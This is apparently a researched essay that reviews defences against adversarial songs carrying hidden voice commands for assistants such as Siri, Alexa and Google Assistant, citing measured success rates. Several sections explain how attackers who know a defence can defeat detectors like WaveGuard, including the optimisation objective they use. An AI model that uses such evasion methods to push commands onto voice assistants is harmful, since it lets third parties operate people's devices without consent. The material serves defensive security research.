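Yuan and colleagues called their first defence "audio turbulence". The recognizer transcribes a sound twice, once as it arrived and once with added noise, and treats it as an attack if the transcripts differ. In a test with the command "open the door", songs made to be fed to the recognizer as files almost always failed when the added noise had about 3% of the sound's power, while ordinary input remained recognizable. The defence failed against songs made to be played over loudspeakers, which still had a very high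 success rate because the search that produced them had already included random noise.

Their second defence, "audio squeezing", lowers the sampling rate (the number of samples per second) and again compares the transcripts. A recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so lowering the rate from 8,000 to 5,600 removes everything between 2,800 and 4,000 Hz. A recognizer can usually still transcribe the speech that remains.

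Chen and colleagues tested downsampling on Devil's Whisper songs that had worked on IBM's service after playback and recording. Baolin Zheng and colleagues tested it on Occam and NI-Occam, the two attacks they introduced in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021).

| Altered audio | Reduced sampling rate | Share that still worked |
|---|---|---|
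| Yuan and colleagues, made for use as files | 70% of the original | 0% |
| Yuan and colleagues, made for playback | 70% of the original | 8% |
| Devil's Whisper, recorded after playback | 5,600 per second | 20% |
| Devil's Whisper, recorded after playback | 5,200 per second | 0% |
| Occam, made for use as files | 12,000 per second | 0% |
| NI-Occam, made for playback | 12,000 per second | 30% |

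Downsampling makes ordinary speech harder to recognize. Yuan and colleagues report that the recognizer still understood 91% of ordinary input. If that rate held for everyday commands, someone who gives 20 a day would have about two rejected, even if they never encountered an altered song. Chen and colleagues say that ordinary voices remained recognizable, but give no percentage.

Smoothing replaces each sample with an average of the samples around it. Chen and colleagues suggested it without reporting a test. When Zheng and colleagues averaged over one neighbour on each side, Occam's success rate fell from 100% to 20% and NI-Occam's from 60% to 40%. With three neighbours on each side, Occam failed completely but NI-Occam stayed at 40%.

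NI-Occam probably survives processing better because it rebuilds much of the spoken command inside the music, so processing that preserves speech also preserves the command. This also makes the command easier for people to hear. In a listening test, 37 volunteers identified most of an NI-Occam command after one hearing in 4% to 12% of their answers, depending on the target device, while nobody did in the Devil's Whisper survey.

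### Comparing transcripts

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, developed the comparison of transcripts into a more general detector. It flags a sound x as an attack if:

CER(f(x), f(g(x))) > t

Here f is the recognizer, g is a transformation of the sound and t is a threshold. CER, the character error rate, is the number of letters that must change to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Yuan and colleagues treated any difference between the transcripts as an attack. Using a threshold avoids flagging ordinary speech because of small differences.

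The researchers tried five transformations. Three were simple: downsampling, filtering, and rounding each sample to one of a smaller number of levels. The other two reduce the sound to a compact description and then rebuild it. Mel inversion keeps only the strength of the sound in frequency bands spaced roughly as people perceive pitch, and estimates a new sound wave from those strengths. Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes each sample as a weighted sum of the p samples before it, plus a remainder e:

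x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + aₚx(n−p) + e(n)

The weights a describe how the speaker's vocal tract shapes the sound. LPC keeps them and replaces the remainder with random noise, so a perturbation survives only if it changes the weights.

Hussain and colleagues tested the detector on 100 clips of recorded speech and altered versions of them. Against three attacks that hid a chosen phrase but were not designed to evade the detector, it classified 95% to 100% of clips correctly with every transformation. Qin and colleagues had designed one of these attacks for simulated rooms.

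The detector works without retraining the recognizer, but it requires transcribing each clip twice. The two transcriptions can run at the same time. On an ordinary processor, the transformations took at most 0.8 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds for DeepSpeech to transcribe a clip.

The test did not include songs or playback through a loudspeaker. People often talk to assistants while music is playing, and even mild processing may change how a recognizer transcribes that speech. The detector could therefore produce more false alarms in a living room than it did with recorded speech.

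### Attackers who know about the defence

From an attacker's point of view, a defence that transforms the sound is one more distortion to include in the search, as Yakura and Sakuma included echoes. Hussain and colleagues tested this by searching for a perturbation δ that minimizes:

ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + ℓ(f(g(x + δ)), y), with |δ(t)| ≤ ε at every instant t

The first term makes the recognizer transcribe the altered sound as the phrase y, and the second makes it transcribe the transformed version the same way. If both succeed, the transcripts match and the detector does not flag the sound. Where a transformation had no usable gradient, the researchers approximated one. Others had used the same approach to break many image-recognition defences that had looked strong in their first tests.

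The last column of the table compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak needed to fool DeepSpeech when it had no defence.

| Transformation | Detector's accuracy, unaware attacker | Detector's accuracy, informed attacker | Peak of the informed attacker's perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | 1.1 times |
| Rounding | 98.5% | 50% | 2.7 times |
| Downsampling | 100% | 50% | 4.2 times |
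| LPC | 100% | 86% | 6.2 times |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 95.5% | 6.2 times |
| LPC, louder perturbation allowed | – | 50% | 27 times |
| Mel inversion, louder perturbation allowed | – | 50% | 30 times |

Half the clips were altered, so 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. The three simple transformations had looked nearly perfect, but an attacker who knew about them defeated them by modestly increasing the perturbation. Mel inversion and LPC kept working until the perturbation was clearly audible, so the researchers recommend them.

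Needing a louder perturbation may be less of an obstacle to someone making altered songs. The perturbation that defeated Mel inversion had a peak about 18% as high as the speech's. In the Devil's Whisper songs, the perturbation averaged 25% to 40% of the music's amplitude, and most listeners heard noise or talking. The comparison is rough because it sets peaks in speech against averages in music, but it suggests that a defence that only forces the attacker to be louder may not stop an attack that is already quite loud.

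Another detector transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares it with the start of the full transcript. The two usually match for ordinary speech but often differ for altered audio, because the attacker computed the perturbation for the whole recording. Zheng and colleagues found that this detector perfectly separated Occam's files from ordinary commands. For NI-Occam it scored only 68%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. According to Hussain and colleagues, other researchers later fooled the detector every time by accounting for several possible cutting points when computing the perturbation.

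Yuan and colleagues did not test either of their defences against an attacker who knew about them. Neither did Chen and colleagues, though they warned that an attacker who knew the sampling rates could prepare for them. Their downsampling figures are therefore best read as results against an attacker who does not expect it. Even AudioHijack's most successful detector, which looked for unusual attention inside the model, became much less reliable once the attack took account of it.

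### Training the recognizer to resist

Adversarial training takes the attacker into account from the start by teaching the recognizer with altered audio. It looks for the model parameters θ that minimize:

the average over recordings x of the largest loss ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) for any δ smaller than ε

In this formula, y is the correct transcript. At each training step, the computer looks for the perturbation that harms the model most, then adjusts the model to withstand it. A larger ε prepares the model for stronger perturbations.

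Zheng and colleagues retrained a small Kaldi model in this way. NI-Occam's success rate fell to 30% at the mildest setting they describe, but the recognizer's word error rate on ordinary speech rose from 10.7% to 19.8%. A setting that stopped nearly all the altered audio lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and at a higher setting training no longer converged to a working model.

Training on only five hours of speech took ten days on six graphics processors. If the time grew in proportion, a 1,000-hour collection would take the same equipment more than five years. A large company could use far more processors, so the loss of accuracy is the more serious objection. Few owners would accept almost twice as many mistakes from an assistant to avoid an attack that nobody has confirmed outside a laboratory.

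### Checking the source of a command

An assistant could also check whether a sound came from a person, regardless of its content. Chen and colleagues suggested detecting loudspeakers, either by the electromagnetic field they produce or with a model trained on how they sound. They did not test this, and noted that an attacker might avoid detection by playing the song from further away. But they had tested most of their own songs within 50 centimetres, so the attack could also fail from further away. Rejecting all sound from loudspeakers would also exclude people who speak through a speech synthesizer.

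Amazon has worked on a similar check that uses the Echo's several microphones. A sound reaches the nearest microphone first, and the differences in arrival time indicate where it came from. Popular Science's *An ‘acoustic fingerprint’ should keep Alexa from waking* explains that a television stays in one place while a person may move around. A person sitting on a sofa also stays in one place, so the system also considers the character of the sound.

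Amazon trained such a system on 311 hours of recordings. According to VentureBeat's *Why Alexa usually won't respond when someone says Alexa on TV*, it improved the recognition of sound from media by 8% to 37%, depending on the type. The system apparently did best on combinations that included singing, which is encouraging for a defence against songs. But VentureBeat does not give the accuracy before the improvement or mention any test with altered music.

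Voice matching accepts a command only from a known speaker. Zheng and colleagues fooled speaker-recognition services with audio files made using Occam, with up to 10,000 queries for each person they imitated. They left two harder problems for later work: fooling voice matching through a loudspeaker, and making one recording that passes both voice matching and speech recognition.

Voice matching should be more useful against a broadcast song than against an attack on one household. A broadcast song cannot imitate every owner's voice, but an attacker targeting one person may be able to obtain recordings of that person's voice.

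Esposito and colleagues got past an Echo's requests for confirmation by playing a spoken "yes", which works in every home. Secret codes would be harder to defeat with one recording because they differ between homes. If owners chose four-digit codes at random, a song containing one guess would match the code in one home in 10,000. But codes protect only the actions that require them, and requiring one for routine actions such as turning on a lamp would make an assistant tiresome to use.

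### Amazon's fingerprints of known broadcasts

Amazon also tries to recognize broadcasts that contain its wake word. An acoustic fingerprint is a compact description of a recording that stays much the same when a television and a room distort the sound. Amazon based its method on a 2002 algorithm by Jaap Haitsma and Ton Kalker, which measures the energy E in each frequency band f at each moment t and derives a series of bits:

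bit(t, f) = 1 if [E(t, f) − E(t, f+1)] − [E(t−1, f) − E(t−1, f+1)] > 0, and 0 otherwise

Each bit records only whether the difference between two neighbouring bands has grown or shrunk since the previous moment, so turning up the volume doesn't change the bits. Two recordings match if only a small share of their bits differ. VentureBeat mistakenly writes that they match when enough bits differ.

Amazon can store audio fingerprints of known advertisements on the Echo itself, so that ideally the device doesn't wake when they play. Because its processor is limited, the Echo holds only a small set, usually for advertisements expected to be on the air. Amazon keeps a larger collection in the cloud, where it also compares each request with some of the others arriving at about the same time. If matching sound comes from at least two other customers, the system treats it as a possible broadcast and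 keeps the fingerprint for a while to recognize later replays.

Amazon said in 2018, in a post quoted in *Alexa Super Bowl Ad* (2018), that its cloud check stops as many as 80% to 90% of devices from responding to an unexpected broadcast. It gave the same range a year later. No independent measurement accompanies the figure, and even at 90%, 10,000 of 100,000 devices would still respond. A Popular Science journalist replayed a joke in which the comedian Stephen Colbert ordered paper towels from Alexa. The journalist's Echo Dot woke briefly and then turned off, as it should if the cloud check works. Apple and Google declined to tell the magazine what they do about the problem.

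Fortune (2018) reported that one Echo owner thought Amazon used a simpler method, marking its advertisements by weakening a range of high frequencies. He filtered those frequencies out of a recording of "Alexa", and his Echo did not wake. A test on one device is weak evidence, and Amazon credited fingerprinting with keeping Echos from responding to its advertisements.

Advertisers have to help the system work. In *Audio Fingerprinting*, its instructions for advertisers, Amazon asks for the finished audio at least 12 business days before a television campaign starts. The three seconds before and after "Alexa" must contain distinctive sound, because a fingerprint of silence can't identify an advertisement. Amazon also advises against using the wake word in advertisements that will play on an Alexa device, because it has no reliable way to stop a device from waking itself. This limitation is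 relevant to the attack that Esposito and colleagues found, in which an Echo obeyed commands from its own loudspeaker.

In principle, fingerprinting should work against altered songs, because it compares sounds regardless of their meaning. Every home would send Amazon the same song with the same hidden command. If people instead spoke to their assistants during the same song, their voices would make the recordings differ. A live radio broadcast would be the easiest case to detect, since many requests would arrive together.

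Matching is harder for streamed songs, because listeners play them at different times and Amazon compares each request with only some of the others. An attack on a single home would produce no second recording to match. An attacker might also release several versions of a song with different perturbations, though the versions might be similar enough to share a fingerprint. Amazon's accounts describe no test with altered songs, so its 80% to 90% figure applies only to ordinary broadcasts.

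Another defence is a second check of the wake word in the cloud, which Amazon's *Cloud-Based Wake Word Verification Improves Alexa Wake Word Accuracy* presents as a way to reject similar-sounding words. It may not help much against a song computed to resemble the wake word itself. Amazon had described such a check for the Echo by 2018, and all ten commands that Chen and colleagues tested on an Echo still worked in 2019.

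### Songs that stopped working on Siri

A company may also stop an altered song from working without intending to. The seven songs that worked on Siri in January 2019 no longer worked by July. Chen and colleagues noted that even a small update to a recognizer can have this effect, because the songs depend on details of the model.

More specifically, they thought Apple might have made Siri ignore speech over music, because only one of the eight simple mixes of a song and a synthesized voice that they played to it worked. But they do not specify which of their two sets of mixes they used. If it was the set matched for SNR, the failures would be little evidence of such a change, because seven of those eight mixes had never worked on their intended devices either.

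Zheng and colleagues later tested an updated Siri on an iPhone 11 and found that five of ten simple mixes of speech and music worked. They played each recording up to three times, from about 15 centimetres away in a quiet laboratory. These results do not support the idea that Siri rejects speech over music in general.

| Target | NI-Occam: commands that worked | Simple mixes at 7 dB: commands that worked |
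|---|---|---|
| Siri | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| iFLYTEK's app | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Microsoft Cortana | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Google Assistant | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Amazon Echo | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

NI-Occam did better than the mixes even though its perturbations were fainter, with an average SNR of 9.7 dB. On Siri the advantage was only one command in ten. With the loudspeaker 50 centimetres away in a noisy café, the success rate on Siri and the Echo fell to 20%.

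Apple's update therefore stopped particular songs but did not make Siri immune to new ones, as KenKu's later success on Siri also showed.

Two groups also made new songs with the Devil's Whisper method and tried them on later versions of the online services:

| Researchers | Google's service | Microsoft's service |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, tested in October 2019 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
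| Zheng and colleagues, published in 2021 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wu and colleagues, published in 2023 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

If the services had steadily become more resistant, the last row would have the lowest figures. The commands and the details of the method varied, so the differences may come from the experiments as much as from the services. Chen and colleagues thank members of another research group for trying to reproduce their results, but do not report the outcome.

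The attack worked less well in tests on a newer Echo, the third-generation Echo Dot used by Esposito and colleagues. Songs made at the standard setting of the Devil's Whisper software rarely woke it, even when played from a separate loudspeaker. Songs with a stronger perturbation, which changes the music more, usually did.

An attacker who makes a song for one occasion can test it shortly beforehand, but a song released on a streaming service has to keep working while companies update their recognizers without notice. The attacker also cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded.

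### Assistants that replaced the ones tested

Some of the products in these experiments have since been discontinued or changed greatly. Microsoft closed the Cortana phone app in 2021 and the Windows app in 2023. In 2025, Google announced that its Gemini assistant would replace Google Assistant on phones, and began introducing it on home speakers. That same year, Amazon launched Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on large language models.

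There appears to be no published test of altered songs played aloud to Gemini or Alexa+. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on audio and video models, lists about two dozen studies of adversarial examples, including KenKu and several later attacks on speech recognizers. Its table names GPT-4o as the target of one study but does not list Gemini or Alexa+. *ALIF* (2024), which presents a newer attack on commercial speech services, describes CommanderSong as failing over the air in a summary of earlier work. This conflicts with the playback results that Yuan and colleagues reported.

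The success rates from 2019 to 2023 therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the new assistants. Both still respond to their old wake words, so part of what a song has to imitate is the same, but their detectors and recognizers may have changed.

A language model could make the attack easier by working out a command from an incomplete transcript. "Turn light" might be enough for it to switch off a lamp, where an older assistant would have done nothing. It could also make the attack harder by detecting that a request makes no sense in the conversation and checking with the user. AudioHijack's tests with audio files do not show which effect would be stronger when the sound is played in a room.

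The 2019 songs would probably fail on the new assistants, as they did on Siri within six months, but that would show little about whether songs made for the new models would work. A useful re-test would involve computing new songs, playing them and the unaltered originals to a current device, and counting every play.
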